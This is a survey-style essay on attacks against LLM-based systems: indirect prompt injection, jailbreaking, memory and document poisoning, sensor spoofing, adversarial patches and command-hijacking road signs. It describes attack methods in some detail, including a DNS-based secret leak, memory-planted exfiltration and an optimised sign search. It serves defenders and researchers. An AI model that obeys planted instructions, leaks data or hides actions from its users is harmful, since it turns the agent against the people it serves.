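# Cyber, physical and cognitive attacks on systems built on large language models, and what security science offers their defence

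## What are cyber, physical and cognitive attacks on an LLM-based system?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Developers usually combine an LLM with standing instructions, a memory, tools such as search or email, and sometimes cameras and motors. The whole assembly, including the people it serves, is an LLM-based system. A system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps is also an agent. An attacker can reach an LLM-based system through its software, its physical surroundings, or what it treats as true, and many attacks combine these routes. The term "cyber-physical-cognitive" has no standard definition, and authors also define "cognitive attack" differently.

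### A delivery drone and its parts

An LLM-based system might be a drone that delivers parcels to private houses, with a language model planning each flight. The delivery company gives the drone standing instructions to deliver the parcel, keep clear of people and return when the battery runs low. The drone stores notes from earlier visits (a dog in the yard, a gate that sticks). It receives messages from the public and from a supervisor at the depot, and takes pictures with a camera. A conventional program, the flight controller, turns an order such as "move four metres north" into motor speeds many times a second.

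*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides machines of this kind into four layers. On the drone, the camera and the software that interprets its pictures make up the perception layer. The language model is the decision and reasoning layer. A planning and control layer, which includes the flight controller, turns intentions into motion. The last layer is the physical environment, which here includes the garden, the wind and the customer on the doorstep. The stored notes should be considered separately from these four layers because they carry information from one flight to the next, which can include information from an attacker.

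Before each decision, a program gathers the company's instructions, the latest picture, any new messages and the relevant notes. It converts them all into tokens, the numerical units a model processes. A text token is a word or part of one, and a model that accepts pictures receives them as similar units. The model takes in the tokens as a single sequence and continues it with a plan in words, such as "descend to the lawn, release the parcel, climb". Another program translates the plan into commands for the flight controller. The drone moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

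Much of the trouble arises because an LLM reads instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Older software can keep the two apart. In a parameterised database query, for example, the programmer sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction. Inside an LLM, by contrast, "there is only ever 'next token'", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (SQL is the usual language for querying databases). Developers do mark where the operator's instructions end and someone else's message begins, and they train models to give the operator's text priority. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that nothing inside the model enforces. A sentence in a stranger's message can therefore work as an instruction. Security researchers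 use the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting such sentences in material that a model will read.

### Three kinds of attack

A cyber attack enters through software, networks or stored data. A physical attack enters through objects, sounds or signals in the system's surroundings. A cognitive attack corrupts what a model or a person believes or infers, regardless of how it enters. A model's "belief" here means the answer it gives or acts on, with the confidence it reports, and implies nothing about consciousness. If a drone's plan lists number 12 as the customer's house and the drone flies there, then for security purposes it believes that the customer lives at number 12.

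An attack can fit more than one of these definitions. "Cyber" and "physical" describe how an attack enters the system, while "cognitive" describes a kind of damage, so one attack can be both physical and cognitive. A fuller description of any attack includes where it enters, what it corrupts and where the harm occurs.

| Attack on the drone | Where it enters | What it corrupts | Where the harm lands |
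|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen maintenance password raises the flight controller's speed limit | Software, over the network | A controller setting | People and property under the flight path |
| Someone on the ground dazzles the camera with a lamp | Light in the surroundings | The camera picture | The delivery, and perhaps the drone |
| A neighbour tells the company's public message line that the customer has moved house | A message | The model's belief about the address | The customer, who loses the parcel |

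Small changes can alter which categories an attack belongs to. If the neighbour had painted the same lie on a board beside the gate, the attack would have been physical as well as cognitive. The lamp attack would also be cognitive if the model misidentified the glare as fog and so planned a detour.

The way in and the harm need separate columns because they are often in different parts of the system. An attack may start in one component, move through others and do its damage somewhere else. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Humayed, Lin and colleagues, 2017) made this point about systems without language models, sorting attacks on them into cyber, physical and cyber-physical. In one of its examples, a utility can switch off household electricity meters remotely, so an attacker who gained that control over enough meters could cause a blackout just by sending data. *From Thinker to Society*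 (2026) describes similar attacks on LLM agents, in which malicious instructions arrive in a web page, an email or a document and the damage appears only later, when the agent misuses a tool.

The middle column is sometimes hard to fill in. Ma and colleagues argue that a significant class of failures in LLM-run machines comes from mismatches between layers, with no single part at fault. For example, a drone might misread an image slightly and make a slightly wrong plan, which puts it slightly out of position and makes the next image harder to read. The flight can become unsafe even if each decision is safe on its own. If Ma and colleagues are right, an attacker may need to cause only the first small error, and an investigator who inspects each component afterwards might find no sign of an intrusion.

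### What security is meant to protect

Computer security has an older set of terms for what an attack damages. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it, integrity means nobody alters information without permission, and availability means information and services are there when people need them. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) quotes a corresponding list of threats that the computer scientist Carl Landwehr drew up in 1981: unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and unauthorised withholding. A thief who copies the drone's notes and learns which customers are away breaches confidentiality. The intruder who changes the speed limit breaches integrity, and the lamp makes the camera unavailable.

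The neighbour's lie doesn't fit the list well, because the message line accepts messages from anyone and the neighbour didn't break into anything or alter any record. Cybenko and colleagues noticed this gap when they studied false information on the web, where anyone may post. They extended integrity to cover whether the information a user gets from a system is correct, as well as who had permission to change it. This extension matters a good deal for an LLM-based system, because access controls can establish that the neighbour was allowed to send a message but not where the customer lives.

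Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, apply confidentiality, integrity and availability to the human mind. Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away a secret, breaches confidentiality. Misinformation breaches the integrity of a person's reasoning. Availability concerns a person's attention. An attacker can exhaust the people who investigate alarms by setting off a large number of false ones, which Huang and Zhu call an informational denial-of-service attack. They cite Sony in April 2011, when the company's security staff were occupied with a flood of junk traffic and overlooked the theft of personal data on 77 million PlayStation Network customers.

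Similar attacks work on models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarises experiments in which Zhou and Wang rewrote the text an agent retrieved, changing how certain it sounded. In some cases the agent kept rechecking and used up to 194% more tokens. In others it stopped checking too early, and accuracy fell by roughly 22%. The manipulation also got past content filters. A drone that hovers while its model repeatedly verifies an address loses availability, as it would if its camera were dazzled, and drains its battery.

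### Two senses of "world model"

To choose an action, a system must predict what the action will do, and engineers call whatever makes that prediction a world model. The term has two senses. In the first, the world model is implicit in the LLM. If someone asks what will happen when the drone releases a parcel over a pond, the LLM answers "it will get wet" from patterns learned in training, without using a separate component. In the second, the world model is a simulator that engineers train to make these predictions. It takes the scene's current state and a proposed action and generates the state that should follow, so the drone can compare several plans before flying any of them.

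An implicit world model tends to be weak on the hard parts of flying. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing, so a plan can make sense in words and still end in a collision. For example, "Set the parcel on the balcony table" sounds sensible, but the downdraught from the rotors could tip the table over. They add that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. A descent that works in still air may fail in a gust, and checking only the wording of the command will miss the difference.

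A separate simulator, or world model, can represent some of what the words omit, but it also adds a component to attack, with its own inputs and training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines with bodies, lists the world model as a separate target, alongside the understanding of instructions and the chain of reasoning. This category includes both false descriptions of a scene and predictions that break the rules of the world being predicted.

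### From misled software to misled people, and back

The idea of attacking a computer with false information predates the systems that made such attacks practical. In *The Mesh and the Net*, a 1994 paper for the US National Defense University, Libicki sorted attacks on networks into physical, syntactic and semantic. Physical attacks destroy wires, switches and other equipment. Syntactic attacks, such as viruses, disable the operating logic of a computer or network. Semantic attacks insert false statements into a network as though they were true. Libicki suspected that semantic attacks might be the most dangerous in practice and physical attacks the least, the reverse of how casual observers would rank them.

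Libicki based his case on a distinction between programs, which act, and data, which he wrote "is only acted upon". Computers at the time accepted data from strangers but seldom accepted programs, which limited what a virus could do. He expected this protection to weaken as networks began to carry programs along with data and as software agents began to converse with one another on their owners' behalf.

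One of his examples is a software loan officer. The program detects that many applicants want their money paid into accounts at a "People's Bank of the Third World", which is missing from the list of registered banks. It infers from the number of applications that its rules are too strict, and relaxes them. Every application is fabricated, and the bank is a front for illicit arms transfers. The attacker gets the program to change its rules by supplying many false cases, without breaking into the lender's computer or inserting a command.

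Another example combines cyber, physical and cognitive elements. A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when its sensors and connected computers indicate that an earthquake is coming. An attacker feeds false signals through the sensors and network links, the safety system wrongly concludes that an earthquake is coming and shuts the reactor down, and the region loses power. Libicki thought this case manageable because engineers can foresee it and test for it.

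He did not think the threat was close. In a later book, *What Is Information Warfare?*, he compared speculation about semantic attacks to Victorian speculation about combat between aircraft. Few systems of the kind he had described existed, and he expected digital signatures and human oversight to be in place by the time they became common. The book also gives a test for recognising such an attack, which is still a good one: the system keeps working, and its users think it is working correctly, but its answers are "at variance with reality". A successful semantic attack therefore does not alert the operator as a crash would.

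The security writer Bruce Schneier brought Libicki's scheme to a wider audience in 2000 with *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, which recast the three classes as successive waves. He was responding to a hoax on 25 August of that year, when a distributor of press releases published a forged announcement that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. The share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the forgery. Schneier defined semantic attacks as those that target "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", and concluded that any remedy would have to deal with people.

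At Dartmouth College, George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson studied the human version of the problem in the Semantic Hacking Project, which ran from 2001 to 2003 and presented its first results in 2002. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, recount how the team recast semantic threats as "cognitive attacks" to emphasise human interpretation. One of the project's cases was the manipulation of shares in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, in 1999. Three people bought the stock at between 5 and 17 cents, used many names to post more than 500 messages about an imminent buyout, and made $364,000 when the price reached $15 within a day. They did this without breaking into a computer, relying on readers to believe that the messages came from many different people.

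Cybenko and colleagues defined a cognitive attack as one that cannot achieve its goal unless people change their behaviour. They contrasted it with "autonomous" attacks, which run entirely inside computers and networks, and they contrasted Schneier's misled humans with Libicki's misled software agents. The second contrast is slightly oversimplified, because Schneier also discussed fooling computers. He considered this more serious because a program cannot demand the corroboration that a person would instinctively look for. He also observed that the biggest losers in the Emulex hoax were investors with preprogrammed orders to sell. People believed the forged press release and the price fell, which triggered those orders without any further human decision.

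The Dartmouth group also considered attacks on software agents. Thompson, in *Semantic Information Infrastructure Protection*, calls feeding misinformation to autonomous agents on a battlefield a primary example of a semantic attack, and reserves "cognitive" for attacks on a human user. One of the project's proposed defences, information trajectory modelling, compares incoming data with the course the data should plausibly follow. It could, for example, detect when a weather sensor's readings depart from both the forecast and the historical record. Software can run this check to protect other software, so the defence does not depend on a human victim. For most of the following two decades, though, cognitive security focused mainly on people, and Huang and Zhu still define a cognitive attack as one that manipulates human actors through their cognitive vulnerabilities.

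Researchers who study LLM agents now apply the word "cognitive" to machines. *A Survey on Agentic Security* uses "cognitive attacks" for the corruption of an agent's reasoning, planning and self-checking before it uses any tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has a "cognitive layer" for attacks that feed an agent false premises, so that it builds a harmful plan from steps that each look harmless. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses "cognition" for the processes that turn observations into beliefs, goals and plans, and notes that an agent with wrong beliefs can act wrongly and confidently while all its tools work as designed. Other papers do not use the word. For example, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) sorts threats into conventional, adversarial and conversational. In this literature, "cognitive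 attack" can therefore refer to an attack on a person's cognition or a machine's, depending on the paper.

LLMs revive Libicki's original case because, like the software he anticipated, they take in statements from strangers in ordinary language, draw conclusions and act on them. They also remove the protection he started from, which was that data could not act as instructions. The neighbour's message is data, but the model reads it in the same sequence as its instructions and can follow it. Digital signatures help less than Libicki hoped, because they show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether it is true. Schneier warned as early as 2000 that signatures would not solve the problem.

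In *The Future of Information Security*, an essay from the late 1990s, Libicki noted that few combinations of words can make a rational person seize up or flood their friends with pointless messages, because people process meaning and screen out harmful nonsense. He expected computers that processed meaning to gain the same protection and to inherit the human weakness for plausible falsehoods, and he added that for a long time "computers will be easier to con than people". LLMs have certainly inherited the weakness, but they have only part of the protection. They reject a good deal of nonsense, yet a well-placed sentence can still work on them as a command works on an ordinary computer. The drone is therefore open both to deception and to something close to the old syntactic attack, and one message can carry both.

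In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe an agent as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which is the OODA loop of military theory. The weakness starts at the observing step, because the agent cannot authenticate its inputs: "A sticker fools computer vision, a string fools an LLM." Malicious input may then stay in the conversation history and spread to later interactions and to other agents.

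Libicki proposed running two kinds of security side by side. Systems such as air traffic control and funds transfer should remain closed, with a strict line between permitted and forbidden users and code. Systems that have to learn from the outside world need continual judgement about the reliability of what they take in, and their core functions must be simple and tightly locked. The delivery drone combines both kinds of system. Its flight controller is the kind he wanted to keep closed, but it follows commands from a model that reads messages from anyone.

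## How can planted text take over an agent's actions and memory?

An attacker can leave instructions in something an agent will read later, and so take control of the agent without breaking into it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on an email assistant. The user asks the assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. One email, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows them and summarises the rest of the inbox as usual. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

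### From a planted sentence to an action

Indirect prompt injection happens in four steps:

1. The attacker plants text where the agent is likely to look, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a program's source code.
2. The agent retrieves the text during an ordinary task, and the software around the model adds it to the tokens the model is processing.
3. The model treats the planted text as an instruction, because nothing inside the model reliably separates it from the user's request.
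4. The model requests an action, and a tool carries it out with the user's permissions.

The last step is why a hijacked agent can do more damage than a hijacked chatbot, which can only print misleading text. The email assistant can delete, forward and send messages, and the mail server accepts its requests because they come from the user's own account. The harmful action may also look like part of the job. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose such actions, so a monitor for odd behaviour would detect only an email assistant marking an email as read.

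People often can't see the planted text. It can sit in parts of a web page that browsers don't display, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines and labels for screen readers. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues) also describes websites that detect when a visitor is an agent and send it a different page from the one a person would get. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Keuper in which white-on-white text in a scientific manuscript made LLM reviewers considerably more likely to recommend acceptance.

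Instructions aimed at AI systems are rare on the open web, but they exist. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, about one for every 78,000 addresses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 7,887 injections in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Some of these may not be attacks. A header named "X-AI-License", for instance, could be a site owner's notice to visiting bots.

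### How jailbreaking differs

The user is the attacker in jailbreaking but usually the victim in indirect prompt injection. In jailbreaking, the user asks for help that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime, and disguises the request as fiction or role play. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never interact with the agent. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish attackers by their access. An external attacker can change only the material an agent retrieves, while a user-level attacker controls the agent's input.

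Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects it much better against jailbreaking than against injection, because an injected instruction can ask for something harmless. Marking an email as read, for example, is wrong only when the user didn't ask for it. To resist injection, a model has to work out whose instruction it is reading, and the content of the request may not show this.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, tested harmful user requests and web-page attacks on the same systems. They ran seven models inside six configurations of open-source web-browsing agents, and left out any task that an agent couldn't do even without an attack. When the user made the harmful request, agents using Claude Opus 4.5 complied in 3% of the remaining cases and agents using GPT-5.2 in 6%. When the attack came from a web page, both figures rose to 36%. Agents using Qwen3-VL-30B,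 a smaller open model, complied more often when the request came from the user (58%) than when the attack came from a web page (28%). Doing well against one attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent will do well against the other.

Jailbreaking has become harder but still works. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts.

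### Early measurements

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested whether hidden text in a web page changes a model's summary of it. They built 282 pages in matched pairs, one clean and one containing a hidden instruction. They judged by hand that the instruction had influenced 41 of 140 summaries by Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 of 140 by Gemma 9B (16%). One invisible line told the model to write like a pirate, and it summarised some customer reviews in pirate talk.

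Franklin and colleagues cite this work as a study of 280 pages, which is about the size of the dataset, but only half that number could have produced a success. Every success came from four of the eight hiding techniques: page descriptions, programmers' comments, transparent text and hidden scripts. Instructions in screen-reader labels and image descriptions had no recorded effect. Verma and Yadav gave the models each page's full source code along with its visible text, so a system that passes on only the visible text would avoid some of these attacks. The models had no tools, so the experiment shows that hidden text can influence an answer but not that it can cause an action.

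The *WASP* benchmark (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text could take over an agent's actions on working copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The attacker could post on these sites like any other member but could not alter the pages themselves. The user gave the agent a small job, such as upvoting a post, while the attacker planted text meant to make it do something harmful, such as changing the email address on the user's account. Each agent was tested on 84 combinations of user task, attacker goal and style of injection.

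WASP counts an agent as partly hijacked if it starts to pursue the attacker's goal, and fully hijacked if it achieves that goal. OpenAI's o1 model was partly hijacked most often, in 86% of cases, but it completed the attacker's goal in only about 17%. Most of the other agents completed it in less than 5%. They often started pursuing the attacker's goal but then clicked the wrong thing, got lost or drifted back to the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence".

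Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, which is the range for partial hijacking. Full hijacking is the relevant measure for a user worried about losing an account, but partial hijacking is a better guide to future risk because it shows how often an agent would cause harm if it were capable of finishing what it started. By that reasoning, full hijacking should have become more common as agents improved, unless models also got better at ignoring planted instructions.

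### What changed in 2026

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they wrote stronger ones. They gave the agent a task that it could complete only by reading the planted text, and they replaced a conspicuous title with one that suited the page. They also had a second model revise failed attacks for up to five rounds, using the target's reasoning as feedback. The new attacks succeeded 17% of the time (±8 percentage points) against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. Nikolić and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, since a better attacker might succeed more often.

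Human attackers also still succeed. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack.

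The competition's 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is far below the 36% that Wu and colleagues recorded for the same model. Part of the difference arises because the competition's rate covers every attempt, including people's early drafts, while Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent had shown it could do. Competitors also had to conceal their attacks, which made success harder.

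The tasks differed too. Some of the 158 injection tasks in *Harness Matters* contain no injected text. In one, a form for choosing courses includes a field for a credit card number, and the attack succeeds if the agent fills it in. With the browsing agent SeeAct, attacks of this kind succeeded 50% of the time, about as often as those with planted instructions. The 36% therefore partly measures how readily an agent fills in any field on a page. Training a model to recognise suspicious commands won't fix that weakness, because these tasks don't contain any.

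The software around the model, often called a harness, also has a large effect. It controls how much of a page the model sees and turns the model's choices into clicks. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate for injection tasks ranged from 8% with the Skyvern 1.0 harness to 49% with SeeAct. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial products, Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use, which had success rates of 17% and 14%.

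A persistent attacker can try again, so a success rate for one attempt can be misleading. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards cut the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Without safeguards, about a fifth of the attacks still failed after 200 attempts, which suggests that the model resists some attacks reliably and is weak against others.

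Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest agent safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in this area. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, none of the attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark.

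These are large improvements, but a score of zero doesn't rule out a successful attack. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers, however, look for an attack that works rather than choosing at random, and can then use it on many people. Seip and colleagues argue that neither training nor filters for malicious text can rule out a sophisticated injection, and OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved.

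### A leak through name lookups

Injection can succeed even when the user has to approve dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it had a list of commands it could run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which analyses eleven real attacks on agents, describes how an attacker could exploit that list.

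The attacker hid an instruction in a code file. When Claude Code read the file, the model followed the instruction and opened another file, which contained secret keys for online services. It then ran a routine network-testing command from the approved list. The command was meant to check whether another computer was reachable, which first required looking up that computer's name.

The lookup itself leaked the secret. Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to translate names into numerical addresses. A request about a name usually reaches a server run by the domain's owner, who can see the name requested. The model had put the stolen data into a name under the attacker's domain, so the attacker could read the data from the request, whether or not the test that followed worked.

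The command was on the approved list because its normal use is harmless, but its input could contain anything. The agent also had access to secrets that its task may not have required, contrary to the old security principle of least privilege. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw and reported it to Anthropic, which fixed it in June 2025 in version 1.0.4 of Claude Code.

### Poisoned documents and poisoned memories

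This leak could do damage for as long as the stolen keys remained valid, but the injected text controlled the agent only while it was in the model's input. A new session would be unaffected unless the agent read the same file again. An attacker can get round this limit in two ways if the agent stores information between sessions.

One way to plant text is to poison a document store. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can influence any answer that draws on that document. The document may contain an instruction or a false statement that the model repeats as fact.

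The other is to poison the agent's own memory, which holds notes about its users and past work. Kim and colleagues distinguish memory that lasts for one session from memory that persists across sessions, and only the persistent kind allows an attack to carry over. An attacker could use both methods against the drone from the previous section. Suppose the delivery company keeps a collection of guides to local streets, and someone adds a guide with a false address. The false guide will mislead the drone when it searches for that street, but not on other flights, and staff can correct the problem by finding and removing the guide.

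Now suppose the drone reads the false address on a board beside a gate and writes it in its notes. Even if the neighbour takes the board down that afternoon, the drone will start its next flight with the false address. The note looks like something the drone learned for itself. Unless the system records where each note came from, neither the model nor an investigator can easily tell the false note from a genuine one.

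A poisoned memory is part of the agent's own record, which the system may load at the start of every session. A poisoned document can also survive unnoticed for years, but it stays outside the agent, in a collection that staff can inspect, and does nothing until a search retrieves it. Some systems search their memories the way they search documents. In those systems, an attacker can plant an entry that looks innocent until a particular situation brings it up, which Franklin and colleagues call latent memory poisoning.

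Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning as an attack by someone who already has access to the agent's internal parts, and they consider such attacks severe but less practical. This understates the danger when an agent can write to its own memory, because an outsider then needs only a successful injection to make the agent store the malicious text.

### SpAIware

ChatGPT's Memories feature stores facts about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and applies them in later conversations. In 2024 Rehberger showed that an attacker could use a web page or document to plant lasting instructions through this feature in the ChatGPT app for macOS. He named the attack SpAIware.

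The user asked ChatGPT to look at a page or document that contained an injection. The model followed it and saved the attacker's instructions as a memory. In later conversations, the app supplied that memory to the model along with the user's genuine preferences. The model then added an invisible image to its replies, with the user's words written into the image's web address. To display the image, the app had to request that address from the attacker's server, which sent the user's words to the attacker.

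*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the attack sent out all of the user's later conversations. The copying would continue even if the user closed the original page and started a new chat about something unrelated. The injection had to work only once, so even a low success rate is more serious for an agent with a lasting memory. The 3% of attempts that succeeded in the competition each produced one harmful action, whereas a single success here gave access to months of conversations.

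In September 2024 OpenAI updated the macOS app so that stolen text could no longer leave through image addresses. Web pages and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory, and a user whose memory already contained the attacker's instructions still had to find the entry in the list of memories and delete it.

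## How can signs, sounds and sensor signals redirect a machine controlled by an LLM?

An attacker can redirect a machine by putting something in front of its camera or microphone, without sending it a file or a message. To redirect the delivery drone, an attacker might aim a laser at its lens, lay a printed pattern on the lawn, or hang a sign on a roof falsely describing the roof as a safe place to land. These attacks exploit different weaknesses.

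The laser creates a false sensor signal, so the picture no longer matches the scene. The camera records the printed pattern accurately, but the attacker has designed the pattern to make the model misinterpret the image. The camera also records the sign accurately, and the model reads it correctly, but then makes the mistake of acting on it. Only the sign requires a model that understands language, because an ordinary obstacle detector would register it as a flat rectangle.

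Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, based on what the attacker makes untrustworthy first. A laser corrupts the raw sensor input, whereas a sign leaves that input accurate and the trouble starts when the model treats words in the scene as a command. A second camera might therefore reveal that a laser has dazzled the first, but it would not help against a sign, because both cameras would record the same words.

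### False sensor signals

Sensors often respond to things that their designers never meant them to measure. A microphone can pick up speech carried by ultrasound, which people can't hear, or by a laser beam whose brightness varies with the sound of the speech. *SoK* (2025), an overview of such attacks, gives a range of up to 25 metres for lasers aimed at microphones. It also reports that holding a laser on a small target from far away often takes a fixed mounting, and that electromagnetic attacks usually require the attacker to know which frequency affects the sensor.

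Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, tested how these signals affect robots run by vision-language-action models. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements directly, without the written plan that the drone's model produces. The attacker in this study can aim signals at the sensors but has no access to the software and doesn't know which model or sensors the robot uses.

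The study covers eight attacks from earlier security research. Six target cameras:

- a laser that blinds the camera
- a projector that adds a false image
- a flickering laser that paints coloured stripes across the picture
- electromagnetic interference that produces stripes
- electromagnetic interference that joins parts of different frames together
- ultrasound that confuses the image stabiliser and blurs the picture

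The other two attacks target microphones. One drowns out the user's instruction with inaudible noise, and the other adds a voice command that people nearby can't hear.

Lu, Chen and colleagues simulated the camera attacks at three strengths and ran all eight attacks against four models in LIBERO, a simulator for robot manipulation tasks. They then used the results to choose attacks for a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. All the models were vulnerable, but how vulnerable depended on the model, the task and the attack. Adding attacked examples to the training data made the models more robust without harming their normal performance.

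The simulated microphone tests support narrower conclusions than the camera tests. The experimenters represented a drowned-out voice by replacing the instruction with the word "None", and a spoofed voice by adding a command not to move. The tests therefore show how a robot behaves once the attacker's sound has got through, but not how often it would get through in a noisy factory.

The spoofed voice also combines a false sensor signal with language. Speech-recognition software turns the signal into words, and the attack works only if the model understands them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes attacks like those in *Phantom Menace* as bypassing semantic reasoning entirely, which is true of a blinded or blurred camera but not of a spoofed voice.

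### Images altered to mislead a model

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to push a model towards a wrong output. To people, it looks like meaningless colour. Older patches made image classifiers mislabel objects, and recent ones make robots fail at their tasks. Many patches work only on the model the attacker designed them for, but *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues) describes a way to make a single patch that also works on robot models the attacker hasn't seen.

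*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested several patches on two open models, OpenVLA and π0, in LIBERO. With a patch called VLA-Hijack in view, OpenVLA completed 0% to 7% of its tasks and π0 completed 8% to 40%, depending on the group of tasks. With a picture of a second robot arm added to the scene, OpenVLA completed 1% to 7% and π0 completed 25% to 61%. The extra arm is a recognisable object rather than a computed pattern, and it contains no words. It apparently confuses the model about which arm is its own, so the proposed defence compares the camera's view with the joint positions measured by the robot's sensors.

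Targeted lighting can also disrupt robots' tasks, as Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) showed in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. The standard remedy is to train the model on attacked examples, but they found that a model trained to ignore changes in lighting can lose the ability to tell colours apart. A robot trained this way may withstand the attack but be unable to pick out a red block.

Patches seem to work less well when a model describes the scene and reasons in words before it decides. In an emergency-landing test on the model LLaVA-v1.6, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture, including most of the rooftop, produced the attacker's chosen answer only 10% of the time. A patch covering 64% of the picture succeeded 40% of the time, but would be too large to hide. The attacker's goal was also harder than in the LIBERO tests, because making a robot choose a particular roof takes more control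 than making it fail. The experimenters ran this test to compare patches with their own attack, which used signs that the model could read.

### Choosing the words and colours of a sign

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) examines signs that hijack vehicles run by large vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and answer in text. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". The attack extends indirect prompt injection from web pages and emails to signs in the street.

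The attacker can display a sign but can't touch the vehicle or tamper with its camera feed. The attack is "black-box", so the attacker can send the model pictures in advance and see its answers, but can't inspect its internal workings. The attacker is also assumed to know the vehicle's task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, which is a generous assumption. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak.

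A sign with a command on it often fails to redirect the machine. In one test, a driving system had stopped at a crossing while people were walking across. It stayed stopped when the experimenters added a sign with a two-word instruction to carry on, and also when they used a one-word sign with the same meaning. When they changed only the colours of the one-word sign, the system decided to drive on.

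The wording and appearance of a sign therefore have to be chosen together. Burbano and colleagues do this in two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases, tests them on the target and uses the results to suggest better ones, reducing the whole vocabulary to a short list. The second stage searches combinations of phrase and colour. It starts by sampling evenly across the search space, then repeatedly shifts towards the regions that produced the best results, which concentrates the search on the signs most likely to work.

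The search has to find one sign that works in many pictures, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the vehicle will be when its camera captures the scene. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Here Iᵢ is one of the attacker's pictures of the scene, g adds the sign to it, and p is the instruction given to the vehicle's model. The model's answer is f, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works.

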